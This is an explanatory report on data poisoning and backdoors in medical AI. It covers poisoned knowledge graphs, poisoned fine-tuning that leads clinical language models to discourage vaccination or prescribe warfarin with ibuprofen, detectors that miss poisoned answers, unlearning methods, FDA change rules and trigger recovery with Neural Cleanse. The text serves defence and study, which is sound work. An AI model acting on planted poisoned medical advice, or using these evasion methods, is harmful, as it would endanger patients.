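Harmful passages should be much rarer in a clinic than in this test. If 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, the check would catch about 92 of them and flag roughly 5,600 harmless ones, a precision of 1.6%. Radiologists already have this problem with language models used to check their reports for mistakes. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a study of left-right mix-ups, which occurred in 1.47% of one kind of report and 0.57% of another. The study's detector did much worse on real reports than on artificial test sets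 in which half the reports contained errors.

### Running the check over the corpus

The check screens only what the model writes. It might stop a harmful answer from reaching a patient, but it leaves both the training set and the model poisoned. A flagged answer also doesn't identify the training document that caused it, unless the model repeats memorised text.

A developer could instead run the check on the corpus before training. Having GPT-4 read every document would be expensive, but *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a cheaper filter, built to remove documents about biological threats. A word list lets about 92% of documents through without further checks, and a small classifier examines the rest. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model. A medical version could use a list of drugs and diseases to decide which documents need the graph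 check.

*Deep Ignorance*, however, filters by topic and removes accurate and inaccurate documents alike. A medical developer has to keep the accurate ones, so false alarms would be a serious problem. At the rates above, a check of one million medical documents, 1,700 of them fake, would flag about 1,560 of the fakes and more than 560,000 accurate documents. False alarms could be even more common for full articles than for the short passages in the test, because an article may make dozens of claims, and a single true claim missing from the graph might be enough to flag it.

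Extracting claims would still be useful if the developer grouped documents by claim instead of deleting them. An expert could then decide once whether aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke, without reading 1,700 articles that say it does. The dates and sources of those articles might also show that they came from a single campaign. This approach would need its own test on training documents, since Alber and colleagues' results concern model outputs.

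### Poisoning the reference

The check also depends on the graph being right. Software builds such graphs by extracting facts from millions of papers, so a fake paper can add a false fact. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues built a graph of drugs, diseases and genes from 3,818,528 papers. They then attacked it with Scorpius, a system that generates a fake abstract to promote a chosen drug for a chosen disease.

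Researchers use these graphs to rank drugs by their relevance to a disease. Adding one fake abstract to the 3.8 million real ones moved 71.3% of the tested drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 into the top ten. Scorpius often links the drug to something else near the disease in the graph, because a direct link would be easier for a defender to spot.

Alber and colleagues' check only looks up whether a triplet exists, which may be easier to exploit than a ranking. In a simpler experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the drug and disease names in real abstracts with names from 2,000 unlinked drug–disease pairs. Standard extraction software then linked at least 30% of the pairs. If an attacker used this method to add a false link to BIOS and also planted the same claim on the web, the poisoned model's answer would pass the check.

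When papers report different relationships between a drug and a disease, the software in this experiment uses the one that most papers report. A single fake abstract about aspirin and stroke would probably be outvoted by the many genuine ones, but an abstract about a new drug may be the only one. Yang and colleagues found that new and rare drugs were more vulnerable, as were graphs built from preprints, which have not been peer reviewed.

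The researchers also built a filter for suspicious links. At its strictest setting, it blocked much of the attack but also rejected many real links, which made the graph less useful. A filter based on GPT-4 let through 78.2% of the fake abstracts even when it was set strictly.

### Poisoned fine-tuning sets

Attackers can also target the much smaller datasets used for fine-tuning. In the preprint *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BioGPT, a biomedical language model, on 65,000 Mayo Clinic notes about breast cancer patients. They put the poison in question-and-answer pairs used for further training, whose answers named a drug the attacker wanted to promote, and left the notes unaltered. In one example, the model recommends mesna instead of Tylenol for pain, although doctors normally give mesna to protect the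 bladder during chemotherapy.

Das and colleagues call the planted drug name a trigger, but it doesn't activate anything, because it appears in the model's answer rather than in the question. After their first attack, the model named the planted drugs far more often than a clean model did. Measures of fluency and similarity to a reference answer barely changed, as one would expect when the main difference is a drug name. An oncologist reading the training pairs would be much more likely to notice the poisoning than someone relying on those measures. In the second attack, model poisoning, Das and colleagues edited the parameters directly.

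Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, a separate team from the one behind Scorpius, fine-tuned several models on 1,000 summaries of intensive-care patients' notes. The poisoned answers advised against a COVID-19 vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin, or ordered unnecessary scans. They tested each model on notes from about 200 other patients:

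| Model and training answers | Recommended the vaccine | Recommended the dangerous drug combination |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, clean | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o, poisoned | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, clean | 100% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned | 12.9% | 94.5% |

The attacks grew stronger as the poisoned share of the training set rose, and those promoting CT scans and X-rays levelled off only at around 75%. Some backdoors, by contrast, need only a few hundred examples in a set of any size. This result fits the earlier suggestion that the share matters when clean data contradict the poison, because here every clean answer about the vaccine contradicted it. An attacker would have to control much of the fine-tuning set, which is realistic for a dishonest contractor but not for one annotator among many.

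Yang and colleagues report that the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on medical exams, though the results varied. GPT-4o trained to discourage vaccination scored 69.9% on one exam, against 73.6% for its clean counterpart. With standard errors of about 0.7 points each, chance is an unlikely explanation for that gap. But the model trained to order unnecessary scans did slightly better than its clean counterpart on all three exams, so a developer could not rely on exam scores to detect poisoning.

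### Larger weights as a warning sign

In the same study, Yang and colleagues looked for signs of poisoning in the model itself. Developers often fine-tune large models with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small additional matrices. The researchers compared the largest absolute weight values in these matrices across copies of Llama-3.3 70B trained with 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned examples. The values tended to be larger when more of the data was poisoned.

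Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether a model's weights are unusually large without a baseline, and a hospital that receives one finished model has none. The comparison also used very high levels of poison, so it doesn't show whether 1% would be visible. Shrinking the weights reduced the success of the X-ray attack from 100% to 72% but did less against stronger attacks.

Rephrasing the question was another partial defence. If a model's advice changes when the wording changes, something may be wrong. Rephrasing cut attack success by an average of 43 points in the fine-tuned GPT-4o and 17 in Llama-3.3. But when the attacker included rephrased questions in the training set, it cut success by only about 10 points in GPT-4o and not at all in Llama-3.3.

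When used as a judge, GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate at telling clean answers from poisoned ones, far worse than guessing would be on an even mix. The poisoned answers gave plausible medical reasons, such as a patient's weak immune system, which would sometimes be valid.

### Filters for words, sources and quality

Many text defences look for an odd word. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) describes a defence against triggers that are short, rare strings such as "cf" or "mb". The defence scores each word by its influence on the classifier and the attention the network gives it, then misspells any word that dominates. The developer sets the cutoff from scores on clean text, and so chooses roughly how many false alarms to accept. An article claiming that a dangerous drug is safe contains no such trigger. The tests used ordinary text classification, not medical tasks.

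*SCOUT* (2025) tested a defence against backdoors on medical text. In three classifiers that recommend a therapy, the defence reduced attack success from 95–100% to 25–44%, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 2 points. In seven medical chatbots, attack success with the defence was 0–52%. The small change in clean accuracy doesn't establish the false-positive rate, since a model can lose some sound training examples without getting noticeably worse.

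Developers filter medical pretraining text mainly by source and quality. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes a medical language model whose developers used small models to pick out medical web pages and scored the pages for quality and value. Medical experts added textbooks, guidelines, papers and real cases. Selecting trusted sources should keep out most of the fake web pages in Alber and colleagues' scenario, but not a fake paper that reaches a trusted archive.

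Filtering text by a quality score gives weaker protection, because the fake articles imitate scientific writing. It can also remove useful text. Jia and colleagues cite a study which found that the filtering of C4, a widely used web corpus, disproportionately removed certain kinds of content, some of it about health.

### A true finding that contradicts the old consensus

Doctors once avoided beta blockers in heart failure because these drugs weaken the heartbeat. Large trials in the 1990s showed that several of them reduce deaths in many of these patients. A developer filtering medical text when the first of those trials appeared would have found that it contradicted common practice.

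A knowledge graph compiled from earlier papers would have no triplet linking beta blockers to heart failure as a possible treatment, so the check would mark the trial's conclusion false and pass an article repeating the old advice. Alber and colleagues also tried asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true, but they told it to answer "false" if the matter was still under research or debate, so a new finding would fail that test too.

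Updating the graph would solve only part of the problem. If it included both old and new papers, the old claim and the new one could both pass, because the program checks only that a triplet exists. Alber and colleagues tried rules against incompatible relations, such as "may treat" and "contraindication", but left them out of the final version because someone would have to write them by hand.

The other filters would be no better at telling the trial from a fake one. A source filter would accept the trial if a journal published it but might reject it as a preprint. A quality filter would probably accept both reports, and a search for odd words would find nothing in either. Fine-tuning a model on the new advice might enlarge its weights, as poisoning does, because both push the model away from its earlier answers.

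A reader can tell a real trial report from a fabricated one by checking outside sources to see whether the trial was registered, whether the named hospitals took part, and whether the journal published the report. Goh and colleagues recommend that developers document where their training data came from, how they selected it and which filters they applied. With such records, a developer could hold back an article that fails the graph check until someone confirms the trial, instead of deleting it.

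## Removing poisoned examples and undoing their effect

Deleting poisoned X-rays from a dataset protects models a developer trains later. The developer also has to replace or repair any model already trained on those X-rays, which is harder if the detector missed some poisoned images or flagged clean ones.

### What deletion costs

Suppose 250 of a million X-rays are poisoned, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector flags about 238 of the poisoned images and misses 12. It also flags 1% of the 999,750 clean images, or about 9,998. A developer who deletes everything flagged deletes 10,236 images, of which only 2.3% are poisoned. The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.024% for half of the flagged images to be poisoned.

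Real detectors can be this imprecise even when poison is more common. In *Delta-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested spectral signatures and activation clustering on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, with 0.25% to 1% of the images poisoned. Precision ranged from 0.3% to 3.6%. In one test, clustering found 99% of the 500 poisoned images but flagged roughly 22,500 of the 50,000 training images.

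### Which patients disappear

Detectors flag images that produce unusual responses in the network, and images of rare diseases do this too. The 9,998 clean images removed from a million may therefore include a disproportionate number of rare-disease images, whereas losing a random sample of that size would barely matter.

Suppose 5,000 of the million X-rays show a rare lung disease. If the false alarms were spread evenly, the developer would lose 50 of these X-rays. If a fifth of the false alarms were in this group, the developer would lose about 2,000, or 40% of its examples of the disease, and the false-positive rate would still be 1%. Ordinary testing could easily miss the damage. A test set of 10,000 images would contain about 50 cases of the disease, and if the new model got ten more of them wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 points.

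Removal may discard more clean examples from some classes than from others. Activation clustering raised false alarms in two of Tamang's runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, and each time it probably flagged about a third of the images in a single class. The rule Tran and colleagues used with spectral signatures is even riskier for rare diagnoses. They deleted 375 images from every CIFAR-10 class, and deleting that many from a diagnosis with 500 images would remove three-quarters of them.

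An experiment in *MUBox* (2025), by Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, suggests that unusual images are hard to replace because a network learns much less about them from the rest of the dataset than it does about typical images. The researchers removed 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set and retrained a network from scratch. When they picked the images at random, the new network still classified about 90% of the removed images correctly. When they removed the 1,000 images that the original network had fitted worst, the new one classified only 67.3% of them correctly, although its accuracy on the ordinary test set fell only from 93.24% to 92.75%. Some of the worst-fitted images may have had wrong labels, and the experiment did not measure how well the network recognised other images like them.

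The group that loses out could also be an ethnic minority, very old patients, or everyone at a small hospital with an old scanner. None of these experiments recorded patients' characteristics, so they don't show how often this happens. A developer can check for this before deleting anything by comparing the share of images flagged in each diagnosis, age group and hospital.

### Keeping some of the flagged images

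A physician could correct the labels of flagged images instead of deleting them. This is clearly better for flipped labels, because the X-ray is genuine and only its label is wrong. It may also be better for pneumonia X-rays with a white square and the label "clear". Deleting the 238 flagged ones leaves the 12 missed ones as the only images with a square, so the model could still learn to label a square "clear". If a physician relabels the 238 as "pneumonia", most of the images with a square have the correct label.

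The model might then learn that a square means pneumonia, which is a new error. The developer could prevent this by adding the square to some healthy X-rays labelled "clear", but that requires knowing the trigger. Relabelling does nothing against clean-label poison, whose labels are already correct.

*Down-weighting* keeps every flagged image but makes it count for less during training. If each flagged image counts for a tenth of an ordinary one, the 2,000 wrongly flagged cases of the rare disease have the weight of 200, which is better than none. But the poisoned images also keep some weight. Because nothing in the clean data contradicts an artificial trigger, a network that trains for long enough may still learn the backdoor.

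Expert review could restore the clean images, but reading 10,236 X-rays at a minute each would take 171 hours. Reviewers would also restore most clean-label poison unless they compared each file with the scanner's original. A reasonable compromise is to review the flagged images from small patient groups and remove the other flagged images from the training set. For the 2,000 cases above, the review would take about 33 hours. The developer should keep the removed files elsewhere as evidence and in case the detector was wrong.

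### Retraining from scratch

Full retraining means discarding the model and training a new one on the cleaned dataset. If the developer has removed all the poison, the new model can't learn the backdoor from that data. A developer who started from someone else's pretrained network also needs to know that the network is clean, because retraining only the last layers would leave any backdoor in the earlier ones.

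Retraining can plant the backdoor again if some poisoned examples remain. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports that when 1% of a training set was manipulated, retraining failed to remove the harm even when 80% of the manipulated examples were known. In a training set the size of CIFAR-10's, the unknown 20% would be about 100 images.

The 12 missed X-rays in the worked example might be too few to restore the backdoor. In *Delta-Influence*, Li and colleagues poisoned 350 CIFAR-100 images with a BadNets patch and found 96.9% of them, which left about 11. After they retrained the model without the flagged images, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. But another attack they tested, which spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, kept working unless they removed nearly all of its poisoned images.

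Results were quite different for a third attack, Witches' Brew, which slightly alters training images, without changing their labels, so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, yet retraining without them cut attack success from 100% to zero. When they instead removed only the other 80.6%, the attack still worked every time. A small share of the poisoned images caused nearly all the damage, so a developer can't predict from recall alone whether retraining will succeed.

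### Unlearning when all the poison is known

Retraining a large model can be very expensive. *Unlearning* aims for the same result at a lower cost, by changing the existing model so that it acts as if the chosen examples had never been in its training data. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy, to let people withdraw their data from trained models. One standard definition compares the unlearned model U with a model R retrained without those examples:

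$$\Pr[U\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R\in T]+\delta$$

Training is random, so U and R vary between runs, and T is any set of possible models. If ε and δ are both zero, U and R have identical distributions and the unlearning is *exact*. If they are small, the unlearning is approximate but has a guarantee. Most practical methods for neural networks have no such guarantee.

SISA, an exact method, splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model that used it. This saves little if 250 poisoned X-rays are scattered at random over 50 parts, because nearly every part will contain some. If each part holds one hospital's data and one hospital supplied all the poison, only one model needs retraining. However, each model trains on less data than a single network would. In Li, Thuraisingham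 and Wei's tests, SISA started at about 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 93% for a single network.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight approximate unlearning methods under favourable conditions. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. They used two models, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a small language model, GPT-2, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. The attacks included a backdoor triggered by a word such as "Disney" in a review, an indiscriminate attack meant to lower accuracy, and Witches' Brew.

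No method matched retraining across these tests. The simplest one, which just continues training on the remaining clean data, did well against the indiscriminate attack:

| Poisoned CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy before unlearning | After continued training | After full retraining |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 750 | 81.7% | 87.7% | 89.2% |
| 1,000 | 77.2% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| 1,250 | 69.6% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

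But continued training generally failed against the targeted attacks, even though the model's ordinary accuracy stayed competitive. *Gradient ascent*, which reverses the training step on the poisoned examples, weakened Witches' Brew in the image classifier but did not bring a similar improvement in GPT-2. Against the indiscriminate attack, it cut the image classifier's accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

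Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a more sensitive test of whether a model has forgotten an image. Before training, they added invisible random noise ξ to some images and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they calculated g, which shows how the model's error would change with each pixel of the original image, and compared it with the noise:

$$I=\frac{g\cdot\xi}{\sigma\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

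Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model retains no trace of the noise, the values of I average about zero over many images. A positive average means that some trace remains. A common privacy test, which predicts whether an image was in the training set, suggested that most of the methods had worked, but the noise test showed that none had removed the images' influence completely. A hospital could use the noise test to check a vendor's claim to have unlearned the hospital's data, provided that the hospital added the noise before handing over the images and could calculate gradients from the finished model.

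### Why clean data may not undo a backdoor

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for these failures. Poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, so a short repair doesn't fully reverse the change. Poisoned examples also move the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affects. Experiments with simple linear models supported both explanations.

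A toy version of the pneumonia model shows how the second explanation works. Suppose the model calculates the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ measures shadows in the lungs and $x_2$ is 1 if the image has a white square and 0 otherwise. In logistic regression, the gradient for $w_2$ on one image is $(p-y)x_2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ the label. Since $x_2$ is 0 on every clean image, so is this gradient. The developer can train on a million clean X-rays without changing $w_2$, which contains the whole backdoor. In a real network, features share parameters, so continued training may disturb the backdoor, but the loss on clean images doesn't directly penalize it.

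*MUBox* reports more success in removing backdoors. Its developers poisoned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set, with a 4 × 4 pixel patch, and again told every method which images were poisoned. Most methods removed the backdoor and kept the model accurate. Five did not, including L-CODEC, which made the network put everything in the attacker's class. These results and those of Pawelczyk and colleagues can both be right, because *MUBox* used a simple patch and Pawelczyk and colleagues used subtler attacks on images.

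Results were less predictable for flipped labels. A method that encourages many parameters to be zero left the effect of 2,500 flipped labels largely in place, but gave the best balance of removal and accuracy with 5,000. NIU, another method, was among the best at removing the effect of 2,500 flipped labels, but was also among the five that failed on the backdoor. A developer therefore can't choose a method by its average performance, and would have to test it against the kind of attack that happened.

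### Unlearning when some of the poison is missing

All of those tests assumed that the developer had found every poisoned example. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, start from only some of them. Their method builds on Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which looks for parameters that matter much more to the poisoned images than to the training set as a whole, and shrinks them. It works as follows:

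1. Measure how strongly the network's output on the whole training set depends on each parameter. Call the result for parameter i its general importance, $A_i$.
2. Do the same using only the known poisoned images. Call this its poison importance, $P_i$.
3. Choose a threshold α. If $P_i$ is more than α times $A_i$, multiply the parameter by $A_i/P_i$, or leave it alone if that number is above 1.
4. Check how often the network still gives the known poisoned images the attacker's label. If this is above a fifth of its original level, lower α and repeat from the original model, so that more parameters shrink.

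Suppose one parameter has a general importance of 0.02 and a poison importance of 0.40. The ratio is 20, so with α = 10 the method multiplies the parameter by 0.05 and nearly removes it. Another parameter, with importances of 0.30 and 0.36, has a ratio of 1.2, which is below α, so it stays unchanged. General importance is averaged over the whole training set, which still contains the undetected poison, but a few hundred images hardly affect that average. The method also does no further training, so the missed images cannot restore the backdoor.

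Schoepf and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 0.2% to 2% of the images poisoned by a BadNets patch. The developer knew between 10% and 100% of the poison, or, in a separate test, a single poisoned image. They counted a triggered image as "healed" if the repaired model gave it the correct label, and set the result for a model retrained without any poison at 100%:

| Method | Healed, 10–100% of poison known | Change in clean accuracy | Healed, one image known | Change in clean accuracy |
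|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41% | 68.01% | −1.34% |
| SSD | 83.41% | −5.68% | 18.24% | 0.00% |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.68% | +0.04% | 19.49% | +0.11% |
| No action | 18.24% | 0.00% | 18.24% | 0.00% |

Potion repaired the model much better than retraining did, and on CIFAR-10 it took about 11 seconds instead of 141. Results from a single known image varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. The accuracy loss may also be too high for a clinic. A hospital that reads 10,000 X-rays a month could expect more than 100 extra errors among them, while the attack this prevents might affect very few patients.

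The stopping rule in step 4 works because a repaired network no longer gives most of the poisoned images the attacker's label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker's label is also the correct one, so a successful repair would not lower the number of images given that label. The method would keep shrinking parameters until it had damaged the model. Schoepf and colleagues chose the cutoff of a fifth for images with ten possible labels. A model that only distinguishes "pneumonia" from "clear" might need a different cutoff.

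### When the list of suspects contains false alarms

Potion needs a list of confirmed poisoned examples. If a developer gave it the 10,236 flagged X-rays from the worked example, nearly 98% of the list would be clean, and the method would look for parameters important to those clean images. If many of these patients had a rare disease, Potion might shrink the parameters the model uses to recognise it.

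*Delta-Influence* looks for poisoned training images by starting from one image that the finished model misclassifies because of the attack. It estimates how much each training image contributed to that prediction, then gives the misclassified image a random label, blurs or rotates it, and estimates the contributions again. The poisoned images' contributions usually drop sharply. The method repeats this with several alterations and flags the training images whose contribution falls nearly every time.

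Retraining without the images flagged by *Delta-Influence* brought attack success below 5% in all six combinations of three attacks and two CIFAR datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. Activation clustering achieved this in three of the six. But *Delta-Influence* had a precision of only 2.1% to 37.3%, so most of the images it flagged were clean.

Li and colleagues then tried other ways of removing the flagged images' influence. SSD and SCRUB, a method that partly relies on gradient ascent, removed the poison but substantially lowered accuracy, because they also disrupted what the model had learned from clean images flagged by mistake. Continued training on the remaining data worked about as well as full retraining and took less computing. Continued training had done much worse in the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, possibly because they limited it to a tenth of the computing used for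 the original training.

Retraining is therefore the better choice when a detector has found nearly all the poisoned images but also flagged many clean ones, since the model can usually do without those clean images. Potion suits a developer who has a few confirmed poisoned images and suspects that many more remain. A developer with a poor detector and no confirmed cases has no good option yet, and would do better to confirm some first.

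None of the four studies used medical data. The closest medical evidence comes from attempts to repair poisoned language models. Alber and colleagues tried further training, which failed, and Yang, Jin and colleagues tried shrinking the weights, which partly worked. Neither test was proper unlearning, because neither used a list of poisoned examples.

### Deletion requests as a form of attack

Attackers can exploit a developer's policy of letting people withdraw their data. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant et al., 2021) describes users who submit carefully chosen data and later ask the developer to unlearn them. The attack targets unlearning methods that make a quick approximate update and track the possible error. When the error passes a set limit, the developer has to retrain the model from scratch. The attacker designs the data so that deleting them pushes the error past the limit quickly, which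 *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) calls a slow-down attack. It doesn't harm patients directly, but a hospital that planned to fully retrain its model once a year might have to do so every month.

*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes *over-unlearning*, in which a malicious request makes the model forget more than it should. The survey's suggested defences include checking that the data named in a request were in the training set and monitoring the model after unlearning.

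The other kind of attack prepares a backdoor that only unlearning will activate. Suppose an attacker contributes 250 pneumonia X-rays with a white square and the label "clear", together with 500 similar X-rays correctly labelled "pneumonia". The correct examples outweigh the wrong ones, so the model learns no backdoor and passes every test. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the 500. Even perfect unlearning would produce the backdoor, because a model retrained on the remaining data would learn it. The survey lists no defence against this attack. Developers would be sensible to rerun the poison detectors after every large deletion, and to be suspicious when one contributor withdraws only part of its data.

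### Retraining an approved device

In the United States, many diagnostic models are medical devices, which manufacturers can sell only with authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). As the law firm Knobbe Martens explains, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally needs a new marketing submission. Retraining after an attack could well be such a change, since it replaces all the model's parameters. While the manufacturer waits for a decision, the hospital might have to keep using the poisoned version or do without the software.

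Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), manufacturers can avoid the delay by submitting a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised it, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, notes that the plan should cover how the manufacturer will retrain the model for each change.

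According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the planned changes must be specific, limited and verifiable. A change needs a new submission if it falls outside the plan or fails the plan's tests. A plan to retrain the pneumonia model on new X-rays might therefore cover retraining without the poisoned images, if its data rules allow the manufacturer to exclude suspect ones. It would probably not cover Potion, which edits the parameters directly, unless the manufacturer had described that procedure in advance. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer would be wise to ask the FDA.

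Passing the plan's tests would not prove that the backdoor is gone. The FDA's December 2024 guidance, since replaced, said that test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. Using different sites makes it harder for an insider at one hospital to corrupt both, but the test images would still lack the trigger, and the backdoored model presumably passed similar tests the first time. The manufacturer should add a test with triggered images if it knows the trigger, and set a minimum accuracy for rare diseases in case the clean-up removed too many examples of them.

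A manufacturer that builds a medical product on someone else's language model may be unable to retrain that model. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (*National Law Review*, 2026) reports that the discussion paper raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own. The discussion paper sets no rules, and the FDA is taking comments until 19 October.

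The quickest remedy for a poisoned X-ray model may be going back to an authorised version from before the poisoned images entered the training data, while the manufacturer prepares a new one. To choose that version, the manufacturer has to know when the images were added.

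## Input reconstruction as cleaning and as recovery of hidden triggers

A manufacturer that wants to know which images poisoned its model might try to work backwards from a suspicious X-ray or from the model itself. Security researchers use the phrase "input reconstruction" for three operations of this kind, which take in different things and give different answers:

| Operation | Takes in | Returns | Could the result point to a source? |
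|---|---|---|---|
| Input cleaning | An altered input | An estimate of the input before the alteration | No, though it can show which pixels changed |
| Trigger recovery | A trained model, often with some clean inputs | A pattern or phrase that activates a backdoor | Only if someone can find it in the training data |
| Gradient inversion | A gradient or model update | An estimate of the training examples that produced it | Possibly, if it matches a record that somebody holds |

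Qayyum and colleagues explain that in medical imaging, "reconstruction" normally means producing a readable image from a scanner's raw data, which is unrelated to attacks.

### Cleaning an altered image

A cleaner processes every image before it reaches the diagnostic model, in case an attacker has altered it. According to Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, the cleaner is meant to turn altered images back into harmless ones while leaving unaltered images unchanged.

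One kind of cleaner is a *denoising autoencoder*, a network that typically compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers and then expands the list back into an image. The developer adds random noise η to a clean image x and trains the network g to return the original:

$$\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x+\eta)-x\rVert^2$$

The expression inside the average is the sum of the squared pixel differences. Because the short list can't hold every detail, the network learns to keep the patterns that many images share and drop the rest. The developer hopes it will also drop the attacker's changes, but an attacker chooses those carefully, so a network that removes random noise may leave them in place.

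Dong and colleagues give a different objective, which judges the cleaned image by the diagnosis it leads to:

$$\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(\psi(x+\delta)),y)+\lambda\,L(f(\psi(x)),y)\big]$$

Here ψ is the cleaner, f is the diagnostic model, δ is the attacker's change, y is the correct diagnosis and L is the model's error. A larger λ gives more weight to unaltered images, and so to ordinary patients.

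Dong and colleagues warn that cleaning is riskier for medical images than for photographs, because the part that matters for the diagnosis often occupies only a few pixels. For example, a lung nodule might cover 20 × 20 pixels of a 1,000 × 1,000 X-ray and be 30 brightness steps lighter than its surroundings. Erasing it would add 360,000 to the sum of squared differences, the same as an error of 0.6 steps at every pixel, which nobody would notice. An autoencoder trained only on pixel differences is therefore penalized very little for losing the nodule.

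The diagnostic objective penalises erasing a nodule only if the model f is trained to detect nodules. A cleaner trained with the pneumonia model could erase an early tumour without being penalised. It would be safer to give the cleaned copy only to the model and let the radiologist read the original.

According to Dong and colleagues, most work on defending medical image models concerns adversarial training or detection, and only a small fraction involves changing the images. They also caution that defences developed on ordinary photographs are hard to transfer directly to medicine.

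### Reconstruction error as an alarm

An autoencoder can also detect suspicious images without cleaning them. If the developer trains it on ordinary X-rays, it should reproduce similar X-rays well and unfamiliar ones badly. The developer then flags any image whose *reconstruction error*, the squared difference $\lVert x-g(x)\rVert^2$ between the image $x$ and its reproduction $g(x)$, exceeds a cutoff.

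Flagging images by their reconstruction error needs no examples of attacks, unlike the detectors Dong and colleagues describe, which learn from both altered and unaltered images. But if the cutoff is the error that 1% of clean images exceed, a hospital that takes 10,000 X-rays a month will get about 100 false alarms.

As with other detectors, those false alarms would probably mostly involve unusual patients. Researchers also use reconstruction error to look for disease, by training an autoencoder on healthy scans and treating a large error as a sign of a lesion.

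An attacker who knows about the cleaner can treat the cleaner and the diagnostic model as a single model and attack both together:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;L(f(\psi(x+\delta)),y)$$

The limit ε keeps the change too small to notice, and the attacker can add a penalty to hold the reconstruction error below the cutoff. MagNet, a defence from 2017, used autoencoders to clean images and flag suspicious ones. Carlini and Wagner defeated it the same year on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with changes only slightly larger than they needed against an undefended model. They designed their attacks against autoencoders they had trained themselves, and the attacks also worked on MagNet, so a hospital can't rely on secrecy to protect its cleaner.

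Cleaning defends mainly against evasion and does less against poisoning. It might remove a white square from an incoming X-ray and so keep a backdoor from activating, but the backdoor would still be in the model. Cleaning the training images might weaken the faint alterations in clean-label poison, but it can't correct a flipped label. An autoencoder trained on the suspect collection may also learn to reproduce the trigger.

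A cleaned image also doesn't show who altered the original. Subtracting the cleaned image from the received one gives a rough map of the changed pixels. That map would look the same whether a technician edited the file, malware in the archive did it, or someone had connected a small computer to the hospital network, as in the CT scanner test described earlier. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the scanner's original file and the access logs. If the attack was evasion, the investigator also has no training-data contributor to trace, because the image was never in the training set.

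### Neural Cleanse

Trigger recovery starts from the model, so a hospital that has bought a model without its training data can use it. *Neural Cleanse*, published by Wang, Yao and colleagues in 2019, is the best-known method for image classifiers. It assumes that a small patch is enough to make a backdoored model label every X-ray "clear", while a clean model would require changes to a large part of each image.

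For each class t, the method looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the pattern shows through:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x}L(f(x'),t)+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term of the objective favors patterns that make the model assign all the clean images to class t, and the second favors small masks. The method adjusts λ during the search to make the mask as small as possible while the model still assigns nearly all the images to class t.

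This produces a pattern for every class, whether or not there is a backdoor, so the method then checks whether any mask is unusually small. Suppose a chest X-ray model has seven classes and the masks have total sizes of 9, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72 and 75 pixels. The median is 66. The distances from it are 57, 6, 2, 0, 4, 6 and 9, and their median is 6. Neural Cleanse multiplies this 6 by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data, and divides each distance by the result to get an anomaly index. The smallest mask has an index of 57/8.9, or 6.4. This is above the usual cutoff of 2, so the method flags that class and returns its mask and pattern as the likely trigger.

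### Why two diagnoses are too few

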